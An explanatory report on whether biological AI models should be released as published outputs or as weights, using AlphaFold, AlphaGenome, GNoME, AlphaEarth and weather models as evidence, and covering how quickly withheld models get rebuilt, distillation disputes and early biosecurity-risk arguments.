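In biology, the objection is strongest at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who admires the Biosecurity Data Levels, examines how they would have applied in early 2020. Laboratories around the world were studying how the new virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies, and much of their data would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before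 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in early 2020 an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread. An exemption that began automatically, for example when a health authority reported an unexplained cluster of serious illness, would avoid the wait but would sometimes open hazardous data for a false alarm. It would have to take effect very quickly, because even the first genome of the virus, which scientists shared openly on 10 January 2020, would have been level 1 data under the proposed definitions.

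## How much of the scientific benefit published outputs deliver

When a developer publishes a model's predictions but withholds its weights, science loses little if researchers can find most of what they need in the published table, but much more if they usually have to run the model on something new. The best evidence comes from AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind released the predictions and the model in July 2021, and economists have since studied what researchers did with them.

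### The AlphaFold Database

The database opened with about 360,000 structures, including those of almost every human protein. In July 2022 it grew from about one million structures to more than 200 million, covering nearly every catalogued protein, as Hassabis announced in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (2022). The version released in October 2025 holds 241,070,489 structures, according to EMBL-EBI.

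Published counts of the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database's users differ. Hassabis reported more than 500,000 researchers in July 2022. EMBL, the parent organisation of EMBL-EBI, reported over three million people in October 2025. In November 2025, Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues reported 4.5 million users of the website in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*. Website statistics can count the same person more than once, so the lower 2025 figure is safer.

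Far fewer people seem to use the hosted model than the database. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaFold Server, the website for AlphaFold 3, had made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands of researchers" by November 2025. The comparison is rough, because the server opened three years after the database and runs a different model, but it suggests that many more biologists want to look up a known protein than submit a new one.

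Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, give several reasons why a database is useful even though the software is free. Many biologists are not used to running scientific software. Looking up a structure takes seconds, whereas computing one can take hours, and it would be wasteful for thousands of laboratories to repeat the same calculation. Other databases can also display a prediction alongside what else is known about a protein, but only if someone has already made that prediction.

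Published predictions save a lot of computing time. Scientists at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital used AlphaFold 2 to predict 69,118 structures for their own database, AlphaSync. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *New AlphaSync database ensures protein structure predictions stay current*, this would have taken more than 13 years if run one structure at a time, or about 1.6 hours per structure. At that rate, 200 million structures would take more than 37,000 years. DeepMind used a quicker procedure for most of its predictions, running one version of the model instead of five, but few universities could have afforded even that.

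Some research needs the whole table at once. One group compared all the predicted structures with each other and sorted them into 2.3 million clusters of similar shape, which biologists can use to find distant relatives of a protein. A researcher with only the weights would first have had to make 214 million predictions. Downloading the table instead takes about 23 terabytes of storage and two and a half days on a fast connection.

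### Why the database keeps weak predictions

Outside experts persuaded DeepMind to keep its weak predictions and label them. AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. Varadi and colleagues explain that a region scoring above 90 is usually accurate enough for studying where other molecules bind. Between 70 and 90, the general path of the chain is reliable. Scores between 50 and 70 need caution, and regions below 50 often appear as loose strands.

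A low score can be informative. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape when the protein is alone, and Google DeepMind (2021) presented evidence that low scores often mark them. If the company had deleted low-scoring regions, biologists could not have told a stretch with no fixed shape from one that nobody had tried to predict.

The database gives a second confidence measure, for the relative position of any two residues. When a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold can predict each part well but place them wrongly relative to each other, and a picture of the structure would not show the error.

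The labels also helped when a numerical bug spoiled about 4% of the structures in the July 2022 release, or more than eight million. Most people using the table had no practical way to recompute these structures, but the spoiled ones had low confidence scores, which gave careful users some warning. A corrected version followed in November.

### What researchers did with the predictions

*The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025) tries to separate the effects of the database from those of the model. It compares 659 papers that cited only the database article with 13,049 that cited only the AlphaFold 2 article. Papers citing the database article were more often about drug discovery and the causes of disease, while those citing the AlphaFold 2 article were more often about machine learning and prediction methods.

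They then matched each database paper with one from the other group by year and by journal or field. The database papers involved slightly fewer institutions (4.9 on average, against 5.6), possibly because their authors had less need for partners with large computers. The two groups did not differ significantly in numbers of authors or citations.

This comparison is weak evidence, because a citation does not show what someone used. The main comparison by Romasanta and colleagues also excludes another 2,651 papers that cited both articles, which is four-fifths of all the papers citing the database. EMBL asks people who use the database to cite both articles, so the remaining 659 may not be typical. Many of the 13,049 may also have used the database without citing it.

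Hill and Stein (2026) used a better method in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They studied about 570,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a catalogue whose curators link papers to the proteins they concern. Experimenters had already solved structures for about 8% of these proteins, so predictions added little for that group. The predictions gave the other 92% their first structures. If research on both groups would otherwise have grown in parallel, the difference in growth after July 2021 shows the effect of the predictions.

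Basic research on the newly covered proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. This count excludes papers that mainly report a structure, so it reflects work on topics such as what a protein does and which diseases it affects. Papers on the newly covered proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else caused the increase.

Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their estimate is noisy and covers only three years, and drug companies often keep such tests private. Their result is compatible with Romasanta and colleagues' finding about drug discovery, since a paper can discuss drugs without testing any molecules against a newly covered protein.

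The rise in basic research is good evidence for the value of a table, because Swiss-Prot proteins are the kind a biologist can look up. But anyone could also run the open code on them, and Hill and Stein's method does not separate the effect of the table from that of the code. They give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who wanted to know how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish. AlphaFold helped her team propose that three sperm proteins, including one with no known role in reproduction, join together to recognise a protein on the egg. The database held only single proteins at the time, so the team had to run a version of AlphaFold made for groups of proteins, and then tested the idea in the laboratory.

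Experimenters have also used AlphaFold to help solve structures. In X-ray crystallography, researchers often start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their measurements. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, for proteins with no similar protein of known structure, the probability that researchers used a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of the study, more than half of these structures were solved starting from an AlphaFold prediction. A prediction from the database can serve as the starting structure if the database includes the protein.

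Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than others in structural biology. But Hill and Stein found that the total number of new structures barely changed. Productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, as a study cited by Hill and Stein suggests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reduced this problem by matching researchers on their earlier careers, but matching can't account for plans or talents that don't appear in publication records. They also counted citations to the database and the model together, so their estimate doesn't separate the benefit of the published structures from that of the model.

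### What the database leaves out

The AlphaFold database does not include newly designed proteins or proteins discovered since its last update. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* points out that researchers can use the open code for these. The database also excludes very short proteins, most proteins longer than 1,280 residues and, originally, viral proteins. Until October 2025 it had only one version of each protein, although many genes produce several.

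According to EMBL-EBI's *Predicting protein structures using the AlphaFold2 open-source code*, running the code takes a powerful computer and a high degree of skill. Hosted access would help people who have neither, if the service accepts their sequence.

The table also lacks most of the altered proteins that doctors find in patients. Running AlphaFold 2 on these proteins helps less than one might expect, because DeepMind did not design it to show how changing a single amino acid affects a protein's shape, and it often predicts nearly the same structure as for the unaltered protein. AlphaMissense's published scores are more useful for assessing such changes, even though they come without a model.

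Groups of proteins are a much bigger gap in published outputs. Humans have about 20,000 proteins, which can form about 200 million different pairs and about 1.3 trillion groups of three. The proteins in most of these combinations never meet in a cell, so whoever builds a table has to start by guessing which ones do.

In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted structures for about 31 million protein pairs. About 23 million were two copies of the same protein, and the rest were different proteins that an existing database listed as probably touching each other. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that recreating the collection would take around 17 million GPU hours, so even laboratories that have the model weights benefit from the published predictions.

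Only a small part of this collection entered the searchable database in 2026. About 1.75 million same-protein pairs passed Han and colleagues' quality filter and went into the database. They tested the filter on 1,968 proteins known to form pairs with themselves and 2,211 known to stay single. About 86% of the proteins that passed did form pairs, but the filter missed about a third of the true pairs. The error rate may differ in the full collection, where the share of true pairs is unknown.

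Han and colleagues withheld their predictions for pairs of different proteins. Fewer than 1% of these had passed the filter, which seemed to favour pairs of similar proteins. For now, a biologist who wants to know how two different proteins fit together usually still has to run a model.

An entry for a single protein can also be wrong because it leaves out the protein's partners. Human Progress quotes a *Nature* report on a team at Lund University that predicted about 27,000 viral complexes. For some proteins, the team got an accurate shape only by modelling two together.

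### How a table ages

Biologists keep correcting the protein sequences that a table of predicted structures is based on. The AlphaSync team found that 676 human proteins (3.3%) were new or had changed since the AlphaFold Database's last full release in 2022. The genes for these proteins included 62 clinically important ones linked to inherited disorders and 12 that can cause cancer, including the breast cancer gene *BRCA2*.

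Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar figure in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*. They checked the database's 20,504 full-length human entries against the June 2025 catalogue and found that 631 no longer matched. A mismatch can matter a great deal for a particular protein. The corrected sequence of the zinc transporter ZNT2 has about 50 extra residues, and the part that crosses the cell membrane is in a different place in the new prediction.

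The database's sequences dated from April 2021, so about 3% of the human entries went out of date in just over four years. At that rate, most users can rely on an old copy as long as they check that the sequence still matches. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that the database had fallen several years behind. EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind updated it in October 2025, a month before the AlphaSync paper appeared.

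The St. Jude team could repair the table on its own because DeepMind had published the model. The team predicted new structures for the changed sequences and let anyone download them. It also filled some of the original gaps, for example by cutting very long proteins into overlapping pieces. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital's *AlphaSync database keeps protein structure prediction resource up to date* (2025) says the team found a backlog of 60,000 outdated structures when it started. The team intends to update AlphaSync whenever the sequence catalogue changes, currently about every two months.

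Tsitsa and colleagues point out that AlphaMissense's table is becoming outdated too. Google DeepMind has not released the weights, so nobody else can produce matching scores for a corrected protein. Probably few proteins are affected so far, but a doctor whose patient has a variant in one of them may have to use a different predictor.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

In September 2026, Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, a table of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. At one petabyte, it is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database. AlphaMissense covers only changes to proteins, and only 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. The Atlas also covers the other 98%, much of which helps control when and where genes are active. Changes there are harder to interpret.

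Few people could use thousands of predictions for every change, so the company also condensed them into one score. Kahn reports that a score of 10 puts a change among the 10% with the largest predicted effects, and a score of 30 among the top 0.1%. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional 10 points makes the group ten times smaller.

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, tested the Atlas on the genomes of more than 54,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. He was looking for rare changes outside the protein-coding regions that affect the amount of particular proteins in the blood. There are so many of these changes that the ones that matter can easily be lost among chance results. Grouping and filtering them by their predicted effects gave Hawkes 22% more associations than the same analysis without the Atlas. In one region, this cut the candidates from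 526 to four.

Researchers at the Broad Institute also used the Atlas's score on an unsolved case of severe childhood epilepsy and found a suspicious change in *DNM1*, a gene important for communication between brain cells. The Atlas's predictions suggested that the change lengthened a form of the protein found only in the brain, and laboratory experiments confirmed this. Earlier blood tests had been inconclusive because that form is found only in the brain.

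These early successes came from partners the company chose. In a broader test on solved rare-disease cases, the score placed the true cause among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an older method. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, said the predictions were generally less accurate than AlphaFold's and could miss changes in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity from a distance.

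Google DeepMind presents the Atlas as a way of extending the reach of AlphaGenome, which academics can also obtain, and not as a substitute for it. Hawkes compared his result with an analysis that used none of AlphaGenome's predictions, so it does not show how much the Atlas adds for someone who already has the model. The Atlas's main advantage is probably convenience. Geneticists previously had to run changes through a model one at a time, whereas they can now search the whole genome in a browser.

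Researchers still need the model for combinations of changes and for DNA designed in a laboratory. Companies, even Isomorphic Labs, also need a commercial licence for the Atlas, and this limits its benefit for reasons unrelated to its being published as tables.

### Crystals nobody asked for

Each entry in the AlphaFold Database describes a protein that already exists, and often one that somebody is studying. Google DeepMind's GNoME model instead proposes new crystals that should be stable, meaning that they would not break down into other compounds. In November 2023 the company reported 2.2 million candidates in *Nature* and published the roughly 380,000 it considered most stable. It also released code, but not the trained weights.

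Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is evidence that the model can identify compounds that exist, but not that the rest of the list is useful. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found very few compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many of those they examined were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials" before anyone had shown that they had a function.

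This criticism is more about which entries were chosen than about the model's accuracy. A chemist looking for a better battery needs only a few stable crystals that conduct the right ions, contain cheap elements and can be made in a furnace. They can filter the published list of 380,000 stable crystals by element, but it has little information on most of the other properties. With the model, they could propose their own candidates and test each for stability, although they would still need other tools and a laboratory to find out whether any worked.

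A large table of outputs can be of little use if its publisher does not know what users are looking for. DeepMind avoided this problem with AlphaFold because biologists had already compiled the list of proteins they cared about.

### Satellite data that users can adapt

AlphaEarth Foundations, another Google DeepMind model, combines satellite photographs, radar and other measurements of the Earth's surface. In July 2025 Google published the model's outputs for each year since 2017, again without the model itself. For every square of land ten metres across, the dataset gives an embedding, a set of 64 numbers that summarise what the satellites recorded over the year. Places with similar crops, forests or buildings have similar embeddings.

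A person can't interpret the numbers by reading them, but they are easy to build on. An ecologist who wants to map mangroves, for example, can mark a few hundred places where they know mangroves do or don't grow, and train a small program to tell the two groups apart by their 64 numbers. The program can then classify a whole coastline on an ordinary computer. Another user can map wheat with the same data.

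This makes embeddings far more flexible than a table of finished answers. The ecologist supplies both the question and the examples, so Google did not have to predict that anyone would want to map mangroves. A protein database could do something similar by publishing a model's internal summary of each protein, though such data would also help people imitate the model.

AlphaEarth's users still depend on Google's choices of place and time. They cannot map last week's flood from an annual summary or add better photographs from a drone, because both tasks would require the model. Google also has to publish a new set of numbers every year for the maps to stay current.

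### Forecasts that expire

A weather forecast loses its value much faster than a predicted protein structure. Most AI forecasts reach ten to fifteen days ahead, and a more accurate one usually comes out within hours. Old forecasts still help researchers measure how good a model was, but they are no use to a farmer or an airline. Forecasts therefore have to be published continually. If a model's owner stopped publishing, users would have no forecasts left to use after about two weeks, whereas a biologist could keep using a four-year-old copy of the AlphaFold Database for most human proteins.

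Google DeepMind has become less open with its weather models. It published the weights of GraphCast in 2023 and of GenCast in 2024. For WeatherNext 2, launched in November 2025, it offered forecasts through Google's data services and early access to the model on Google's cloud, but did not publish the weights. People who use these forecasts depend on Google to keep providing them on acceptable terms.

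The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation funded by European governments, lets anyone download both the forecasts and the weights of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which began regular operation in February 2025. With the weights, a national weather service could keep running AIFS if the centre withdrew it, or adapt it to its own region.

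A forecaster who has a weather model's weights still depends on others for data. The model starts from a description of the current atmosphere, and producing one takes satellites, balloons, ground stations and a great deal of computing. ECMWF publishes its own description several times a day. Without such data, someone with the weights could only forecast from past weather. For weather, a dependable supply of data therefore matters as much as the choice between publishing the forecasts and publishing the model.

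### Which uses need the model

The table below gives the most restrictive form of release that would serve each use reasonably well.

| Use | Form of release needed |
|---|---|
| Looking up the structure of a catalogued protein | Outputs |
| Comparing the shapes of millions of proteins | Outputs, available for download in full |
| Ranking single changes in a patient's genome | Outputs, updated when reference sequences change |
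| Mapping forests or crops each year | Outputs in the form of embeddings, updated annually |
| Planning around tomorrow's weather | Outputs, updated several times a day |
| Predicting how two particular proteins fit together | Hosted access, unless the pair is already in a table |
| Testing a few newly designed proteins | Hosted access |
| Testing thousands of designs, or confidential ones | Weights |
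| Repairing a table its publisher has abandoned | Weights, or a host that allows bulk use |
| Retraining the model or studying how it works | Weights |

Outputs serve most of the people in this table. Millions have visited the AlphaFold Database, and few of them could have run the model. No study has measured how the scientific benefit divides between outputs and weights, but counting users understates the importance of the weights, because the few people who run and modify models also produce tools and tables for everyone else. A hospital laboratory with a copy of AlphaFold 2 made AlphaSync, and researchers in Seoul and at the chip company NVIDIA worked with EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind on the protein pairs added in 2026. If DeepMind had published only its predictions in 2021, biologists would have had most of the structures they look up today, but they would have had to wait for DeepMind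 to correct or extend them, or for someone else to build a comparable model.

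## Whether others rebuild what was withheld

Withholding a model or its outputs prevents misuse only until someone else produces an equivalent. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights but left viral proteins out of the public database of predictions, and other groups have since filled in many of the missing structures. In 2024 DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3 without the weights, and others have since built several open versions of it.

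### Viral proteins and the AlphaFold Database

The AlphaFold Database originally left out viral proteins. Hassabis spoke of being "careful" with them. A spokesperson said they were left out for technical reasons, which TIME did not describe.

Virologists had a particular need for these structures. Viruses change so quickly that two viral proteins with a common ancestor may no longer have similar amino acid sequences. The proteins' shapes usually change more slowly, so comparing shapes can reveal what an unfamiliar protein does or where it came from. But experimenters had solved relatively few viral structures, so virologists had little to compare.

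Because AlphaFold 2's weights were public, academic groups could make the missing predictions themselves. ViralZone's *Virus structure predictions* lists several of the resulting collections, starting with one published in *Nature* in September 2024. The official database now includes three later collections.

The largest is the Big Fantastic Virus Database (BFVD), from Seoul National University. Its makers used ColabFold, a faster and simpler way of running AlphaFold 2, to predict 351,242 structures, each representing a family of similar sequences. According to *BFVD*, the paper describing the database, more than 62% of the structures had little or no similarity to anything in existing collections.

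A group at the University of Glasgow built Viro3D, a database of structures for over 85,000 proteins from 4,400 human and animal viruses. *Viro3D* reports that this is 30 times the coverage experiments had provided. The group hopes the database will speed up work on vaccines and antiviral drugs for familiar diseases such as hepatitis and for new ones. The group has already used the structures to study where viruses came from. *Scientists launch world's most comprehensive human virus protein database* (University of Glasgow, 2025) says the structures suggest that a protein SARS-CoV-2 uses to infect cells may have come from an ancient herpesvirus.

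The gap in the official database directly inspired a third project, at Lund University, according to the university's *AI powered viral protein models advance global health research*. Odai, Leemann and colleagues (2025) describe about 27,000 predicted structures from viruses that infect all kinds of life in *The Viral AlphaFold Database of monomers and homodimers reveals conserved protein folds*. Through this work, they also found a previously unknown pair of proteins, a toxin and its antidote, which they confirmed in the laboratory.

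Viro3D joined the AlphaFold Database in February 2026, according to Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI now credit all three collections on the database's website and allow commercial use of the data. In EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, Joe Grove, who leads the Glasgow group, calls the viral structures "an invaluable stockpile of molecular knowledge" for dealing with existing and emerging viruses. EMBL-EBI accepts contributions only if their makers used AlphaFold 2 and can give a strong scientific reason for including them.

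Leaving viral proteins out of the database did very little to restrict access to their structures, because from 2021 anyone could paste a viral sequence into DeepMind's own online notebook and get a prediction. Someone interested in one protein needed one prediction, while a virologist comparing thousands of viruses needed tens or hundreds of thousands. The omission therefore probably hindered researchers much more than it would have hindered anyone planning harm.

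The AlphaFold Database also seems to have contained some viral proteins all along. BFVD's makers tried to identify proteins from viruses that infect bacteria, using a wastewater sample. By comparing shapes, they could label 51% with the AlphaFold Database and 46% with BFVD, but hardly any more with both together. They suggest that the AlphaFold Database already listed some of these proteins as bacterial, because many bacteria carry viral DNA in their genomes. A publisher who filters entries by their listed species can easily miss such proteins.

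Excluding some outputs from a release is more effective when the developer also withholds the model's weights, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaMissense, because others then cannot run the model to regenerate the missing outputs. Regeneration is also a problem for the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, since anyone could use AlphaFold 2 to recreate a restricted database of viral structures.

### Five months to a substitute

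Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was harder because groups had no weights to start from. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says the restrictions started a global race to build a version companies could use.

The table gives the main results of that race, starting from the AlphaFold 3 paper of 8 May 2024. The last column comes from *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), which introduces the newest model, OpenDDE. OpenDDE's developers tested several models on 164 recently solved structures of antibodies attached to their targets, and counted a prediction as correct if it fitted the antibody and target together at least roughly correctly.

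| Model | Date | What outsiders received | Antibody predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | By mid-October 2024 | Use of the model | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | 20 November 2024 | Weights, code and training data | 25.0% |
| Protenix | January 2025, version 1 in early 2026 | Weights and code | 50.0% (version 1) |
| OpenFold3 | 28 October 2025, training data in March 2026 | Weights, code and training data | 21.9% |
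| OpenDDE | July 2026 | Weights and code | 66.4% |

The start-up Chai Discovery had a substitute for AlphaFold 3, called Chai-1, ready within about five months. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* describes Chai-1 as closed-source but publicly available, and presents Boltz-1 as the first fully open model of similar accuracy that companies could use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the Boltz-1 preprint to 20 November 2024, nine days after Google DeepMind began giving AlphaFold 3's weights to approved academics. That release cannot have made much difference to Boltz-1, because the Boltz-1 developers must already have done most of their work.

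### Two years to match its accuracy

The early substitutes were less accurate than their developers first suggested. When the MIT team announced Boltz-1, they concluded from a comparison with Chai-1 that their model matched it "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". This conclusion depended on the earlier claim that Chai-1 had matched AlphaFold 3.

Outside researchers later ran all three models on the same immune-system complexes, producing 100 structures for each. The complexes involved antibodies or the receptors that T cells use to recognise infected cells. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* reports that AlphaFold 3 generally did better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1. In a broader test called FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 47.9% of antibody complexes, well ahead of the other models tested, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*.

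In March 2026, the OpenFold3 Team assessed its own model more cautiously in its *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*. The team found it about as good as AlphaFold 3 at predicting single proteins and slightly worse at some combinations of molecules. AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall at placing small molecules such as drugs. Its antibody predictions also improved more with repeated runs than its rivals' did, even when the team ran OpenFold3 and Protenix 1,000 times per complex. The team concluded that no other model had matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule, 22 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

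Some of the difficulty came from details that Google DeepMind had not published. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that the original developers use many small tricks and technical settings that do not appear in the code or the supplementary information. The OpenFold3 team also made mistakes. One bug in its first preview fed the model incorrect information about similar known structures, and another miscalculated the model's confidence scores. The team fixed both before the second preview.

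Open models then overtook AlphaFold 3 on antibodies within a few months. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives FoldBench scores of 67.1% for a second version of Protenix, 71.1% for ESMFold2 and 76.1% for OpenDDE. Tamarind sells access to such models, and it compared them with AlphaFold 3's published score of 47.9% instead of rerunning AlphaFold 3. OpenDDE's developers reported a lower score for their model, 70%. But all these scores are so far above AlphaFold 3's that differences in testing probably don't explain the whole gap.

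OpenDDE may also have come close to matching IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026. OpenDDE's developers say they reached the same level of accuracy five months later, but their own chart of antibody results still shows a gap. They had to rely on Isomorphic's figures because IsoDDE is closed.

The length of the delay therefore depends on how accurate a substitute has to be. Researchers who needed only a weaker model waited about six months for one they could download and change freely. Those who needed AlphaFold 3's accuracy on antibodies waited about two years, unless they qualified for the academic weights. Likewise, if a harmful project needs only rough predictions, withholding the best model delays it only until a mediocre one appears.

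### How predictions train other models

Published outputs can shorten the delay, because other developers can use them as training data. A structure-prediction model learns from examples that pair an amino acid sequence with the shape it folds into. Experiments provide the most reliable examples, but a database such as AlphaFold's provides millions more for free, and someone building a new model can train it to reproduce those predictions. The new model will learn some of the old one's errors, so developers usually keep only the high-confidence predictions and mix them with experimental structures.

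The OpenFold3 team did this on a large scale. It collected 13 million protein sequences, mostly from microbes found in environmental samples. It predicted two structures for each using AlphaFold 2's weights, then kept the one with the higher confidence score. The team was following Google DeepMind's published description of how it made a similar set for AlphaFold 3, using a model that Google DeepMind had also published.

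Boltz-1 was also trained partly on predictions. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) report in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* that they drew half their examples from about 270,000 predicted structures in an earlier OpenFold dataset for the first 53,000 of 68,000 training steps. Predictions therefore made up about 39% of all training examples.

Each rebuild has made the next one easier. The OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data* offers the predicted structures to anyone, under a licence that allows commercial use. OpenDDE's developers trained their model on part of this collection, along with entries from the AlphaFold Database and the predicted protein pairs that Han and colleagues had made for that database. Experimental structures made up only 38% of the examples in one stage of training. Google DeepMind had worked on the protein pairs, so it helped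 produce training data for a model meant to rival its sister company's closed system.

Most of AlphaFold 2's predictions show a single protein, so these models also needed experimental structures of proteins bound to drugs or DNA to learn how such binding works. Published outputs speed up the rebuilding of a withheld model most when they cover the same task as that model.

### Rules against training on outputs

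Google DeepMind's contract terms forbid applicants for AlphaFold 3's weights from using the outputs to train models "for biomolecular structure prediction similar to AlphaFold 3". They may publish predictions, but must make clear that the same terms apply to anyone who uses them later. The company also puts a unique identifier in each weights file, which could help it find out who leaked a copy. Proving that someone had trained a model on the predictions would be much harder, because a predicted structure is little more than a list of atoms and their positions.

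The company's terms for AlphaGenome similarly forbid training models on the outputs without its express permission. The AlphaFold Database has no equivalent rule.

AlphaFold 3's ban on training similar models with its outputs did not prevent others from rebuilding it, because OpenFold3's developers could train on AlphaFold 2's outputs instead. Such a ban can prevent a rebuild only if no older, unrestricted model can supply similar training examples.

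Limits on use can be more effective than contracts. AlphaFold Server has allowed each user up to 30 predictions a day. At that rate, one person would need almost 1,200 years to collect 13 million structures, and 1,000 people working together would need more than a year. One person could get them all from a downloadable table in a few days.

### Copying AlphaMissense from its table

Google DeepMind withheld AlphaMissense's weights partly to prevent its use on other species. People might try to get around this by training a copy on the published table of 216 million scores, all for human proteins. The copy could accept a protein from any organism, but its makers could not use the table to check its answers for other species.

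OpenFold's experiment with coiled and flat stretches of protein suggests that a model can generalise somewhat beyond its training examples. But that model was trained on correct structures, and a variant predictor trained on another model's scores might generalise less well. Training such a copy would also be worthwhile only if it were clearly better than the free predictors that already work on any species.

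### The accusation against six Chinese companies

AI companies are already arguing about distillation of general language models, which people can usually use only through a hosted service. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had done this "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (Bloomberg, 2026). *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (AFP, 2026) reports that they allegedly sent millions of requests to the American models.

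Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. Anthropic has separately accused seven laboratories in China of campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

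If the accusation is correct, a developer can keep a model on its own servers and still lose some of its advantage through the answers it sells. Vetted access should make this harder, because a host that knows its customers can notice when one starts collecting answers in bulk. The six companies had skilled researchers, computers and data of their own, so the case does not show that a less capable group could copy a leading model from its outputs alone.

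### What determines the delay

Developers could rebuild AlphaFold 3 quickly partly because most of the necessary data were public. Boltz-1 and OpenDDE were both trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, with the same September 2021 cut-off date that Google DeepMind used. A model trained on private measurements would be much harder to match.

Only about 2% of the structures in public databases show a protein with a drug-like molecule, while drug companies hold thousands more, according to Robin Röhm, who runs the software company Apheris. Five of these companies are using Apheris's system to train OpenFold3 on their own collections, with 4,000 to 8,000 examples each, without showing the data to one another. An outsider with the same code and computers could not reproduce the result without that data.

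The cost of computing excludes many small laboratories but not companies or large collaborations. The OpenFold3 team trained its second preview on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors, and OpenDDE's developers used 400 processors for most of their training. The Boltz-1 team used about a quarter of the computing that AlphaFold 3 needed, but still relied on help from the company Genesis Therapeutics and the US Department of Energy.

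A published method saves people who rebuild a model a lot of experimentation. Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplementary information, then looked for improvements. Keeping a method secret seems to matter less once an open model exists. OpenDDE's developers had little information about IsoDDE, but they could start from OpenFold3 and Protenix, make a central part of the model three times as wide, and train it on more data. They also knew from Isomorphic's higher accuracy that further improvement was possible.

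More groups probably tried to rebuild AlphaFold 3 than would try to rebuild most scientific models. Thousands of researchers wanted it, and drug companies were willing to pay for an alternative they could use commercially. A specialised model that interests only a few laboratories might go years without an open substitute, even if its data and methods were public.

Defenders can use the delay to prepare if it is long enough. Microsoft's team and its partners needed ten months to repair the weakness they had found in DNA screening software. Boltz-1 came out less than seven months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. If a developer withheld an equally popular model because it created a similar weakness, others might release a substitute before the repair was ready.

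## How much risk released biological models add

Withholding a model for two years protects people only if somebody would otherwise have used it to cause serious harm. Researchers can't test this directly, because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Bengio and colleagues note that thorough studies are rare, expensive and constrained by law. There is even less evidence for biological AI models, because the largest laboratory trial so far tested chatbots.

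### More attackers or worse attacks

Much of the debate starts from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, in which Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models could enable more people to cause harm by giving them knowledge that used to take years of training. He argued that biological design tools, which are AI models that help people design proteins or other biological agents, could instead increase the worst harm that an already skilled group could cause.

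Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, although its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks the researcher probably lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions leave out. A language model that answered questions and helped troubleshoot failed experiments might have supplied some of it.

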